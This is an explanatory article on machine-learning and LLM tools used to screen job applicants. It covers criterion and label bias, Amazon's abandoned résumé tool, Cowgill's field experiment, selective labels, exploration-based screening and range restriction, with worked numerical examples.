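# Machine learning in hiring: problems of fairness, transparency and data quality

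## How machine-learning selection tools work

In machine learning, a program derives a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Employers use it in hiring mainly early in the process, when there are many applications and each gets little attention. A selection tool is software that uses machine learning to score, rank, recommend or reject job applicants. Employers usually get these tools from vendors, the companies that build and supply them. Psychologists have published research on hiring tests for a hundred years, and much of the field's vocabulary comes from them. The main thing machine learning added is the ability to score free text and speech without a human marker.

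### One application, step by step

The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for its report *Recruitment rewired*. The employers volunteered, so the report is a better guide to how the tools work than to how common they are. Its *Key findings* chapter gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate places.

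An applicant to such a scheme sends a CV and answers some questions, perhaps in a chatbot. A few of these are yes/no questions, known in the trade as "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK or a qualification the role requires. A wrong answer ends the application. This step uses a fixed rule and does not yet involve machine learning. In the ICO's example, everyone who gets through then takes an assessment of personality traits that the company considers desirable for the role.

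The next step turns the application into predictors, the pieces of applicant information that the tool uses as input to its calculations. Some are facts, such as years in the last job or the presence of a particular degree. A game yields choices and timings, and a recorded interview yields a transcript. Many language tools also convert a whole passage into hundreds of numbers that encode its wording, none of which has an everyday name.

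The tool then combines the predictors into a score. In the simplest case this is a weighted sum,

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ,

where each x is a predictor and each w is the weight it carries. Other tools use decision trees, chains of splits (more than two years in sales? a second language?) that can pick up patterns a sum misses. The management scholar Michael Campion (2025), in *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, gives the example of extraversion, where a very high level may be as bad for the job as a very low one. Recruiters sometimes choose weights themselves. In the chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO describes "fit" scores that rest on weights the recruiter set for features such as being adaptable or resourceful. In other tools the weights come out of past data.

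A score affects an application only through a rule that determines who advances. The employer may advance everyone above a fixed score or only the top 300 applicants. With a top-300 rule, the score needed depends on who else applies, so the same application can pass in one round and fail in the next. In the process the ICO describes in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), a high score may lead to an interview with the hiring manager, while a score below the threshold may lead to rejection before any recruiter has looked at the application.

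Recruiters who do look at applications usually see them on a dashboard. In one ICO case study, a manager sees a red, amber or green rating next to each candidate's answers. The manager knows to review everyone, but in practice reads the green candidates first, perhaps some amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The manager formally makes every decision, but the rating more or less determines the outcome for the red candidates.

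### Trained tools and LLM screeners

Two rather different kinds of software fit this description, and they go wrong in different ways.

A trained tool is built from records of past applicants or employees, either the employer's own or a pool that the vendor has assembled. The builder first picks a criterion, the outcome that the tool should predict, such as job performance. Job performance cannot be recorded directly, so the records contain a label, a value that stands in for the criterion, such as a supervisor's rating, a productivity figure or whether the person stayed. Training adjusts the tool's weights until its scores for these past people are as close as possible to their labels. The builder then tests the tool on records not used in training.

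The label varies across the studies in Campion's review. Sajjadiani and colleagues (2019) used schoolteachers' applications to predict performance and turnover. Liff and colleagues (2024) scored video interviews and compared the scores with supervisors' ratings of call-centre and maintenance workers. In an earlier study by Campion and colleagues (2016), software learned to reproduce the ratings that trained human assessors had given to applications. The ICO also lists tools that predict whether a candidate will succeed in the recruiter's own selection process, which is again a prediction about recruiters' decisions and only indirectly about work.

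An LLM screener does not require this training. The employer or its vendor instructs a general-purpose large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, in ordinary language to judge applications. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) includes a complete prompt of this kind, written for an experiment on 14 models. In the prompt, the model has the role of an HR hiring manager, receives a job posting and one candidate's profile, and must answer only yes or no to whether the candidate should get a phone screen. The posting lists only the firm, job title, location and date. The prompt does not describe the job's duties or how any earlier hire turned out, so the model has to infer what the job requires from its general training.

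A working system would normally give the model more than that. In the design that Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, describe, the employer specifies the job requirements and the screening rules, meaning how a judgment about qualifications affects who goes forward. It also chooses the form of the answer. Roy and colleagues compare six:

- a yes or no;
- a verdict on an ordered scale;
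- a numerical score;
- a rubric, with a separate assessment of each qualification;
- a choice between two candidates;
- a ranked list.

Two employers that rent the same model can end up with quite different selection tools if they ask it for different kinds of answers. In tests of four models with 210 résumés for 14 jobs, numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than yes-or-no answers did. When a model compared two candidates, the order of the résumés affected which one it chose.

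Some systems use a little local data, though far less than a trained tool needs. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a framework for résumé screening in Japan, gives an LLM a small set of sample résumés as reference points for judging new ones.

A trained tool can inherit flaws in the records used to train it. An LLM screener may not have been trained on such records, but it brings associations from its general training that the employer did not choose. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports using a score to judge fitness for a job. An LLM screener comes with no such evidence for the job in question, so someone would have to collect it separately.

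### The main forms, and how common they are

The employers who spoke to the ICO mostly used the tools before a candidate had met anyone. The main forms are these:

- Résumé ranking, in which software scores CVs and written applications for skills and competencies.
- Scored interviews. The candidate writes answers or records them on video, and software scores the text or the transcript. Some tools also analyse tone of voice to predict personality. The ICO saw no employer using biometric methods such as emotion detection.
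- Games and psychometric tests, common for graduate roles where CVs look alike.
- Chat interviews, in which an LLM asks the questions. In the system that Stuart, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *Beyond the Resumé*, built, the model revises its estimate of the applicant against a rubric as the answers come in. They tested it on simulated applicants.

Estimates of use vary widely depending on who conducts the survey. SHRM, the US professional association for human-resources staff, surveyed members of its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 27% of their organisations used AI in recruiting and 39% used it somewhere in HR, rising to 60% among organisations with at least 5,000 employees. The data are unweighted, so they represent the panel better than they represent American employers as a whole.

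"AI in recruiting" also covers many tasks other than selection. In its 2025 *Talent Trends* survey of 2,040 HR professionals, SHRM found that among organisations using AI to recruit, 66% used it to write job descriptions and 44% to screen résumés. If that 44% still held at the end of the year, roughly 12% of organisations in the later survey would have been screening résumés with AI, though this estimate mixes two samples. The share of applicants screened this way is probably higher, because large employers are most likely to use AI and receive more applications.

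Vendors report much larger numbers. Greenhouse, which sells recruiting software, polled 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries and found that 52% of employers already used AI interviews, according to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026). SHRM's *2024 Talent Trends Survey Artificial Intelligence Findings* (2024) found that 7% of organisations already using AI in hiring used it for pre-screening interviews. Use has surely grown since, but 52% cannot hold for employers in general, at least in the United States. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper that uses nationally representative Census Bureau data for November 2025 to January 2026, reports that 18% of US firms used AI in at least one business function, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight.

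### An example with 1,000 applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. The records label 300 of the A applicants and 100 of the B applicants as able to do the job. The tool advances 300 people, 225 from A and 75 from B. Of these, 180 from A and 60 from B are labeled able.

| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
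| Labelled able | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Advanced | 225 | 75 | 300 |
| True positives (advanced, labelled able) | 180 | 60 | 240 |
| False positives (advanced, labelled not able) | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| False negatives (rejected, labelled able) | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| True negatives (rejected, labelled not able) | 255 | 285 | 540 |

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool advances. Here it is 225/600 (37.5%) for group A and 75/400 (18.75%) for group B.

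In the table, "positive" means that the tool advanced the person, and "true" or "false" shows whether that decision matched the label, which may differ from the person's real ability. If a supervisor with a grudge labeled a good worker "not able" and the tool rejected that worker, the table counts the result as a true negative. The example also assumes labels for all 1,000 applicants, which no employer has, because people who were not hired had no chance to show how they would have done the job.

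Raising the cut-off would remove some of the 60 false positives but add to the 160 false negatives, and lowering it would do the reverse. Employers notice false positives because they hire these applicants and see them perform poorly, but they seldom hear about false negatives, who go on to work elsewhere.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers match on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If "advanced" and "able" are each coded as 1, and the alternatives as 0, the correlation between the tool's decisions and the labels is 0.53. This is higher than for the published tools in Campion's review, which correlate with job performance at about 0.20, or 0.40 after statistical corrections.

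### Why employers adopt them

The first reason employers use these tools is the volume of applications. An employer with 10,000 applications for 100 places won't read them all with much care, and applicants can now use AI to write applications too, which has pushed the numbers up further. At a forum in March 2026, SHRM reported that seven of the ten most common uses of AI in HR were in recruiting, and attributed this to the volume of work there. A closely related reason is cost. Employers can learn a lot by having an expert in the job interview an applicant, but as Stuart and colleagues point out, this is too expensive to do for everyone, so employers filter people early using little information.

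Machine-learning tools can also be more reliable than people, meaning that they are more likely to give the same applicant the same score on repeated measurement. Campion reports that even highly trained raters' scores for the same applications correlate at only about 0.60, and experiments with matched résumés have found that recruiters discriminate by name. A fixed formula gives the same file the same score every time, although it can also make the same error consistently. Campion also calls machine learning "incapable of subjectivity and bias", which is hard to accept of a tool that learned from human ratings.

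Employers mostly report that these tools save time. Among organisations using AI to recruit in SHRM's 2025 survey, 89% of respondents said it saved time or increased efficiency and 36% said it cut costs, but only 24% said it had made them better at identifying top candidates. In SHRM's later survey, 56% said they did not formally measure the success of their AI investments.

### Five difficulties

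The scientific case for the tools is that they can weigh more information than a person can, and so may make more accurate and objective choices. Goretzko and Israel (2021), in *Pitfalls of Machine Learning-Based Personnel Selection*, published in the *Journal of Personnel Psychology*, start from that potential and identify five difficulties in achieving it. Campion cites them on the technical challenges but concludes that there is now enough evidence to support using the tools. Goretzko and Israel were writing about trained tools, since employers had not yet begun to screen applications with chatbots, but each difficulty has a counterpart for LLM screeners. Applied to the 1,000 applicants, the five difficulties are as follows.

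- A valid criterion. Somebody decided what "able" means and which record would stand for it. If the record is a poor stand-in, the tool gets better and better at predicting the wrong thing. An LLM screener may have no explicit criterion at all.
- Transparency, about both the data the tool collects and the way it reaches a decision. The 160 people whom it wrongly rejected may not know that software scored them, let alone which predictor sank them, and the recruiter may not know either.
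- Fairness. Group B's selection rate is half of group A's. The tool might be at fault, or the labels, or the gap might reflect a real difference in preparation for the job, and the selection rates alone cannot settle which.
- Changing data. The weights fit the people and the job as they were when the records were made. A well-written cover letter, for instance, may have said something about an applicant before LLMs could write one.
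- Proper evaluation. The tool's decisions match the labels for 780 of the 1,000 applicants, which sounds good until one notices that rejecting everybody would match for 600. A test on the same records that trained the tool would flatter it further, because a flexible model can fit the accidents of its training data as well as the patterns that carry over to new applicants.

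## What the tool is trained to predict

The label "able" in the example with 1,000 applicants stands in for job performance, much of which employers never record. A nurse's performance includes her clinical skill, how well she calms a frightened patient, and how many mistakes she catches before they do harm. Psychologists call the difficulty of finding a good stand-in the criterion problem, and it is much older than machine learning. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), cites a review of the problem that covers the years 1917 to 1992.

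A measure that stands in for job performance can have two kinds of fault, for which the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) gives the standard terms. Criterion deficiency occurs when the measure omits or underrepresents important parts of performance. Criterion contamination occurs when it includes things that are not part of the job, or when irrelevant factors affect it. A shop assistant's sales figure has both faults, because it leaves out the help she gives to customers who buy nothing that day and depends on which shifts she works.

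SIOP gives an example of contamination in which a supervisor learns that an employee got a top score on a reasoning test and later rates that employee's decision-making highly, partly because of the score. The test then appears to predict performance better than it does. The same thing can happen when a manager has seen a green rating on a dashboard. An employer can reduce deficiency by combining several measures, but it then has to decide how to weight them, and it can get the weights wrong.

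### Four common labels

Employers can use past hiring decisions as labels, as well as supervisors' ratings, output and length of stay. *Scientific, Legal, and Ethical Concerns About AI-Based Personnel Selection Tools* (Tippins, Oswald and McPhail, 2021) lists interim outcomes, such as referral to the next stage, among the things tools learn to predict.

Past hiring decisions are the easiest labels to get, because the employer has one for every applicant, including those it rejected. The vendor Eightfold trained its Match Score tool on hiring data. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) tested the tool by counting candidates as successful if they reached a stage such as an on-site interview, an offer or a job. This is an extremely deficient measure of performance, since the candidates had not yet done any work. It is also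 contaminated by anything irrelevant that swayed the recruiters. Scores that human annotators give to recorded interviews have much the same weakness, and outsiders may not know who the annotators were. *How Data Quality Determines AI Fairness*, by Brandner, Mahlow and colleagues, found only vague descriptions of the annotators in public information from three vendors of automated interviews.

Supervisors' ratings are at least based on the employee's actual work, and they can cover things that sales figures miss. But SIOP reports that ratings also depend heavily on how much the supervisor likes the employee, what the supervisor expects of someone with the employee's qualifications, and whether the two share an ethnicity.

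Length of stay comes straight from payroll, so the record doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But it is a poor measure of how well people work, because a mediocre employee may stay for ten years and an excellent one may leave because of a better offer, a bad manager or a long commute. If one group gets worse shifts or treatment, its members will leave sooner, and a tool trained on the record will give lower scores to later applicants who resemble them.

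Output, such as sales or calls handled, is the most objective of the four measures when a job's results can be counted. Its main weakness is that employees don't all have the same opportunity to produce. A salesperson with a rich territory can outsell a better one with a poor territory, so sales figures will be a misleading measure of ability unless the employer adjusts them for territory before training the tool.

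The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection* (2003), a digest of the profession's own guidelines, advises employers to choose criteria that reflect the job's activities, not criteria that are convenient. By that standard, past hiring decisions are the worst of the four. The choice of criterion probably matters more than the choice of algorithm, since Tippins and colleagues argue that data quality generally affects a tool's predictions more than the machine-learning method does.

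### Label bias

Label bias is error in the labels that is systematically worse for one group, while random mistakes in the labels make a tool less accurate for everyone. Suppose that half of each group among the same 1,000 applicants can do the job, which is 300 of the 600 people in group A and 200 of the 400 in group B. Past assessors recorded everyone in group A correctly, but they recorded only 100 of the 200 able people in group B as able.

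Suppose a vendor builds a tool that copies the labels perfectly, so its correlation with them is 1. It advances 300 people from group A and 100 from group B. It rejects none of the 300 able people in group A, but 100 of the 200 able people in group B. The selection rates are 50% for A and 25% for B, and anyone who trusts the labels will conclude that the gap reflects a real difference in ability.

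The less accurate tool in the earlier table also looks even-handed, because it rejected 40% of the people labelled able in each group. In fact, it rejected between 125 and 140 of B's 200 able people, or 62.5% to 70%, depending on how many of its 15 "false positives" from B could do the job. No test on these records would reveal this, including fairness measures that compare error rates computed from the labels.

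A tool can reproduce biased labels even if its data has no field for group membership. Other predictors are enough if they distinguish the able people whom the assessors recorded as able from those whom they missed. For example, if the assessors marked down graduates of a certain college, the tool can reproduce that bias using the college's name.

### Amazon's résumé tool

The best-known example of this is a résumé tool at Amazon. It was an internal project that the company abandoned, though people sometimes describe it as a court case. The main source is a Reuters article, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which drew on five anonymous sources familiar with the work.

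Amazon began building the programs in 2014. A team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, created 500 models, each for a particular job function and location. The models learned to recognise some 50,000 terms from résumés submitted over ten years, mostly by men. The tool rated candidates from one to five stars.

By 2015 Amazon had realised that its tool was not rating candidates for software developer and other technical jobs neutrally between men and women. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in captain of a women's chess club, and those of graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Common programming skills had little effect on the ratings, because nearly all the applicants listed them. Amazon edited the models to treat those terms as neutral, but could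 not rule out that the models would sort candidates by sex in other ways. It had disbanded the team by early 2017.

Dastin does not say what label the models used, which limits what we can conclude from the case. If the label was whether Amazon had hired the person, the tool learned from recruiters' decisions. If the models simply looked for résumés that resembled the ones on file, the tool barely had a criterion for judging applicants. Either approach could have produced the same results.

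It is also unclear how much influence the tool had. Amazon said its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* attributes the end of the project to the risk of further discrimination. Dastin's sources said the project also ended because the tool often recommended unqualified people and its results were almost random. Amazon would have had reason to drop such a tool even if it had treated women fairly.

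### Biased decisions in, biased decisions out?

Many people drew a general lesson from Amazon's experience. Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, argued that when a tool looks for résumés like those in its training data, it is "virtually guaranteed" to reproduce the make-up of the existing workforce. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

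1. Past decision-makers set a higher bar for group B than for group A.
2. Their decisions shaped the data from which the tool learns.
3. The tool learns whatever pattern best fits those data.
4. The predictors show who belongs to group B, either directly or through proxies, which are predictors that carry information about a protected characteristic.
5. Therefore the tool also sets a higher bar for group B.

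The second premise is ambiguous. The decisions may be the label itself, or they may only determine whose performance the employer observes (the problem of selective labels, covered in the next section). *Bias In, Bias Out* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) showed that the conclusion depends on which is the case.

In their model, managers judge applicants on what is in the file and also on things that nobody records, such as an impression from an interview. A manager hires an applicant if

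expected performance ≥ c + τR,

where c is the ordinary bar, R is 1 for members of group B and 0 for everyone else, and τ is the extra performance that a biased manager demands from group B. Suppose many applicants have identical résumés, and that after meeting them the manager expects performance anywhere from 0 to 100, spread evenly, with the same spread in both groups. The manager hires people from A above 50 and people from B above 70. The A hires then average 75 and the B hires average 85. Three tools that learn from this manager's records will give these predictions for the same résumé:

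| What the tool learns to predict | People in the data | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Hired only | 75 | 85 |
| Whether the manager hired the person | All applicants | 50% | 30% |
| Performance, counting everyone not hired as 0 | All applicants | 37.5 | 25.5 |

The tool in the first row favours group B because only B's strongest members got in and the tool treats them as typical. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. The higher the manager's extra bar, the more the tool favours the group that faced it. The prediction for B is less accurate than the one for A, since the true average is 50 in both groups, but the error is in B's favour. The tools in the other two rows reproduce the manager's bias, which grows as the extra bar rises.

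Bias reversal requires managers to have useful information that the tool lacks. The performance record must also be unbiased, and supervisors' ratings often are not. In the example, if supervisors took more than 10 points off group B's ratings, the effect would turn against B. Finally, the tool must be able to tell the groups apart. Employers usually withhold race and sex from their tools, and Rambachan and Roth show that if the other predictors reveal group membership only imperfectly, the effect can go either way. They illustrated their results with simulations on New York police searches, so the effect remains theoretical for hiring.

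The argument is therefore wrong as a general rule, but it holds for tools that learn to copy hiring decisions. Rambachan and Roth note that work on automated hiring commonly uses these decisions as the label.

### Cowgill's field experiment

A tool may inherit bias and still be less biased than the people it learned from. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, compared a screening tool with human screeners at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company had trained the tool on several hundred thousand applications from a four-year period. The label was whether the applicant had received an offer, the same kind of label as in the third row of the table, so everyone a human screener had rejected counted as a failure.

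The tool scored about 40,000 new applicants and gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. For each of the 800, a virtual coin flip determined what happened next. Half got an interview automatically, and the others went to the human screeners as usual. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment. Screeners chose about 50% of these candidates for interview without any prompting, and the automatic interviews added about another 30%, people whom the tool approved and the screeners would have rejected. (The rest had withdrawn.)

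These extra candidates passed their interviews in 37% of cases. Cowgill reports that they were 14% more likely to pass and receive an offer than candidates whom both the tool and the screeners chose, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, as measured by lines of code added and deleted. The gains came mostly from non-traditional candidates, such as graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without a referral or previous experience. The tool also increased the hiring of women and racial minorities.

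This is good evidence that a tool can beat the people whose decisions trained it, because the coin flip rules out most other explanations. But it covers only one job at one company. The percentages above imply only about 120 extra candidates and perhaps 40 extra hires, a small sample for estimating productivity. The experiment also did not test the tool's rejections, since applicants it scored below 10% went to the human screeners as before. Those applicants made up about 70% of the firm's hires from this pool. The March 2020 draft is unfinished, with placeholders for some figures and only a heading where the results on noise should be. Cowgill (2023) still listed it as a working paper in a November CV.

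Cowgill attributes this to inconsistency in the screeners' decisions. Suppose one kind of applicant passes the interview 60% of the time and another kind 30%, and a recruiter who can interview only one of them prefers the weaker kind. If mood or some other accident leads the recruiter to pick the stronger kind in 40% of cases, the data will show successes in 0.4 × 60% = 24% of cases for the stronger kind and 0.6 × 30% = 18% for the weaker. The tool will then choose the stronger kind every time. If the recruiter picks the stronger kind in only 20% of cases, the figures are 12% and 24%, so the tool will always choose the weaker kind, and the stronger applicants will lose the 20% chance they had. In this example, the tool favours the stronger kind only if the recruiter picked it in more than a third of cases.

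This is consistent with Rambachan and Roth's result that more bias in the data makes such a tool less favourable to the group. They compared tools trained on more and less biased data, whereas Cowgill compared the tool with the recruiters. The two models differ, however, in what they assume recruiters know. In Cowgill's model, any information available to recruiters but not to the tool is pure noise.

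A tool trained on past human decisions can correct recruiters' bias if the label includes a later test, such as an interview, that the biased screeners did not control, and if those screeners let through enough of the disfavoured group for the tool to learn how its members performed. It preserves or worsens the bias if the label is the screening decision itself, if the screeners were consistently biased, or if the later test was also heavily biased. Even in good conditions, the model in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) predicts that some bias will remain unless the screeners picked people at random. Cowgill also points out that experts can be a worse source of training data than novices if they are more consistent. For the same reason, a close fit to past decisions may be a bad sign.

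### The criterion of an LLM screener

When an LLM screener has no label from the employer's records, its criterion depends largely on the prompt. Asking it whether a candidate should get a phone screen amounts to having it predict or imitate a recruiter's decision. Asking for a rubric score on each qualification is closer to using a stated criterion, but someone still has to show that those qualifications matter for the job.

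Researchers can work out which attributes raise or lower a model's scores without being sure what the scores measure. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for the probability of hiring invented freelancers for invented projects, in 172,800 combinations. A weighted sum of the freelancers' attributes accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores. The largest penalties were for too little experience and for no previous work on the platform. But Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a "hiring probability" might include the chance that the freelancer would accept the project, and that asking for a "quality score" might have led the model to apply other criteria.

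Contamination is easier to demonstrate, because a researcher can change something irrelevant and see whether the decision changes. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) changed how résumés were presented without changing the applicants' competence. Models that tracked qualifications better were not reliably more stable. Two simple word-matching programs changed only 4% and 5% of their decisions, far fewer than the LLMs, although they were not better screeners overall.

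Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, object to judging LLM screeners by their agreement with human raters or past hiring decisions, which may be wrong or biased. They instead used the qualifications in 186 real job adverts as the criterion. From each advert they generated pairs of résumés in which one candidate had all the other's qualifications and more, so any sensible screener should prefer the more qualified candidate. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, did so in 96% of pairs, and larger and newer models generally did better than small ones. This method avoids label bias from past recruiters, but it assumes that the advert lists what the job requires. Castleman and colleagues therefore treat success on the test as necessary for validity but not as proof of it.

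Comparisons between trained tools and LLM screeners also depend on the outcome used to score them. In Anzenberg and colleagues' test on about 10,000 candidate–job pairs, Eightfold's Match Score scored 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the best LLM scored 0.77. But the test measured how well each tool predicted how far employers had advanced each candidate, and only Match Score had been trained on hiring data. If recruiters could see its scores when they made those decisions, the outcomes were also biased in its favour. The result is evidence that Match Score better predicts employers' decisions, but it doesn't show which tool would find better workers.

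## Who is missing from the data, and how data age

Even an employer with a sound label has it only for the applicants it hired. It can record how well they do the job, but it never finds out how the people it turned down would have done. Economists call this the selective-labels problem.

In the example with 1,000 applicants, the tool rejected 160 people whom the records label able. If the employer retrains the tool next year on the performance of the people it hired, the new data will include the 60 false positives but not those 160. The tool can then learn to avoid people like the false positives, but it can't learn from its mistaken rejections. If it underrates applicants without a degree, few of them are hired, and the records never contain enough of them to reveal the error.

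Filling the gap with recruiters' decisions doesn't help, because the tool then copies the recruiters' bias, as in Rambachan and Roth's model.

### Interviewing people in order to learn

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested a different approach, in which the tool gives some interviews to people it has little data on. They used records from a Fortune 500 company that received 88,666 applications for business and data-analysis jobs between January 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants at the résumé stage, and about 10% of interviews led to a hire.

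Two tools learned from the 2,617 people whom the company had interviewed in 2016 and 2017. Each then chose whom it would have interviewed from 39,947 later applicants, picking as many people as the recruiters had. The ordinary tool ranked applicants by their predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploring tool added a bonus:

score = predicted chance of being hired + αB

B measures how unusual the applicant is compared with the people in the training data, and α sets how much that counts. Li and colleagues set α at 1.96, so the score is roughly the top of a 95% confidence interval. In other words, the tool ranks people by an optimistic estimate of their chances, which is highest relative to the prediction where the data are thin. With a single predictor x, the formula for B is

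B = |x − x̄| / √Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²,

where x̄ is the average of x and the sum runs over everyone in the training data.

Suppose 100 of 2,500 past interviewees studied theatre, and x is 1 for them and 0 for everyone else. B is then 0.098 for a theatre graduate and 0.004 for anyone else. If the predicted chance of being hired is 5% for a theatre graduate and 15% for a rival, adding their bonuses gives scores of 0.05 + 0.19 = 0.24 and 0.15 + 0.01 = 0.16, so the theatre graduate gets the interview. After 300 more interviews with theatre graduates, their bonus drops to 0.09. If their predicted chance is still 5%, they score 0.14 against the rival's 0.17, and the tool stops choosing them. If they did well in the interviews, the prediction will have risen and they will no longer need the bonus.

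| | Recruiters | Ordinary tool | Exploring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those chosen | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Share of those chosen who would be hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. The first two rows are counts, because the company knew the race and sex of nearly everyone who applied. The tools' figures in the last row are estimates, because many of the people the tools chose never had an interview. Li and colleagues approached this problem in three ways.

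The first comparison covered only applicants who had been interviewed. When the ordinary tool and a model of the recruiters' preferences picked different people from this group, the company had hired 17% to 19% of the tool's picks and 5% to 7% of the recruiter model's. This comparison may be unfair to the recruiters, who had already screened out the applicants they thought weakest.

The figures in the table come from a second method, which infers the missing outcomes from similar people. If recruiters interviewed one in 20 applicants with a certain profile, each of those interviewees stands in for 20 applicants. The method works only if recruiters did not use information that is missing from the data. This assumption is plausible here, because they never met the applicants and the company's software generally didn't show them cover letters.

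The third method tested that assumption. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much more lenient than others. If recruiters could spot hidden quality, the people chosen by strict recruiters should have done better in interviews than those chosen by lenient ones, but they did not. Among applicants who got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient recruiter, those with high scores from either tool were more likely to be hired.

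These methods agree despite having different weaknesses, so both tools would probably have raised the company's hiring rate per interview. The size of the diversity gain is less certain. Because the study used old records, the exploring tool could learn only about people whom the recruiters had also interviewed. It might choose 50 theatre graduates and get results for only five. Its bonuses would then shrink more slowly than in real use, and it would keep choosing unusual applicants for longer.

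The label "hired" also reflects the company's judgment, including any bias its managers had. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only a small number of hires, and they describe that evidence as noisy. Their main tool used race and sex as predictors, which could be unlawful, but a version without them still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did.

*Making the Cut* (Schumann, Lang and colleagues, 2019) had already applied related methods to deciding which applicants should get further interviews, using data from a US graduate programme in computer science. Li and colleagues, however, found no reports of companies using such methods. An employer can get some of the same benefit more simply by interviewing a few people at random from those it would otherwise reject, similar to the coin flip in Cowgill's experiment.

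### Range restriction

The missing applicants also distort the usual measure of a tool's accuracy, the correlation between its scores and later job performance. If an employer hires only high scorers, its hires all have similar scores, and small differences in score can't account for much of the difference in how well people work. The correlation among hires is then lower than it would be among all applicants. Psychologists call this range restriction, and the standard correction is

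r′ = ur / √(1 + r²(u² − 1)),

where r is the correlation among hires and u is the spread (standard deviation) of scores among applicants divided by the spread among hires.

If the correlation between scores and performance among hires is r = 0.20, scores account for r² = 4% of the variation in performance, or 4 units out of 100. If applicants' scores are u = 1.5 times as spread out as hires' scores, the part that scores account for grows by a factor of 1.5² to 9 units, while the other 96 units stay the same. The total is then 105 units, so the correlation among applicants is the square root of 9/105, or about 0.29.

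The correction assumes that the same straight line relates scores to performance for all applicants as for hires, with the same scatter around it. Nobody can check this for rejected low scorers, because they have no performance record. The assumption fails if recruiters also used information that the score leaves out. If they hired low scorers only after outstanding interviews, for example, those hires will be unusually good for their scores, the line will look too flat, and the corrected figure will be too low. The figure will be too high if the score distinguishes good workers from excellent ones but not poor workers from mediocre ones.

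A vendor may also get a larger u, and so a more flattering result, by measuring the spread of scores among everyone who has ever taken its test rather than among applicants for the job in question. The correlations for the tools in Campion's review rose from about 0.20 to 0.40 after corrections. Correcting for range restriction alone would produce that increase only if applicants' scores were about 2.1 times as spread out as those of hires.

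### Small groups

A group can be in the data and still be too small for a tool to learn much about it. At the company that Li and colleagues studied, Black and Hispanic people made up less than 5% of hires. The company hired about 0.6% of its applicants, or roughly 530 people in more than three years, so fewer than 30 of those hired were Black or Hispanic.

Chance has a larger effect on small samples. The typical error in an average is s/√n, where s is the spread among individuals and n is the number of people. If performance ratings have a spread of 20 points, the average for 500 people is typically off by 0.9 points and the average for 25 people by 4.

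A small group also has little influence on a rule that applies to everyone. Suppose each extra year in the last job goes with 2 more points of performance in group A but makes no difference in group B. If 95% of the records come from A and the groups are otherwise alike, the weight that fits best overall is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 0 = 1.9 points a year. This is close to the correct weight of 2 for A but far from the correct weight of 0 for B. Doubling the data in the same proportions leaves the weight at 1.9.

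Collecting more records from group B reduces the error due to chance, but not label bias. If supervisors rate B's members 5 points too low on average, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical error in B's average with n people is √(5² + 20²/n). This is 6.4 points with 25 people, 5.1 with 400 and 5.0 with 10,000, so adding records beyond the first few hundred hardly reduces the error. The data-governance duties in the EU's AI Act address both errors and gaps in training data.

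### Errors in transcribed speech

A tool can also produce a wrong result because its information about the applicant is wrong. Scored video interviews are especially prone to this because they involve several steps. Speech-recognition software turns the recording into text, a language model turns the text into predictors, and the tool scores those predictors, so a transcription error affects every later step.

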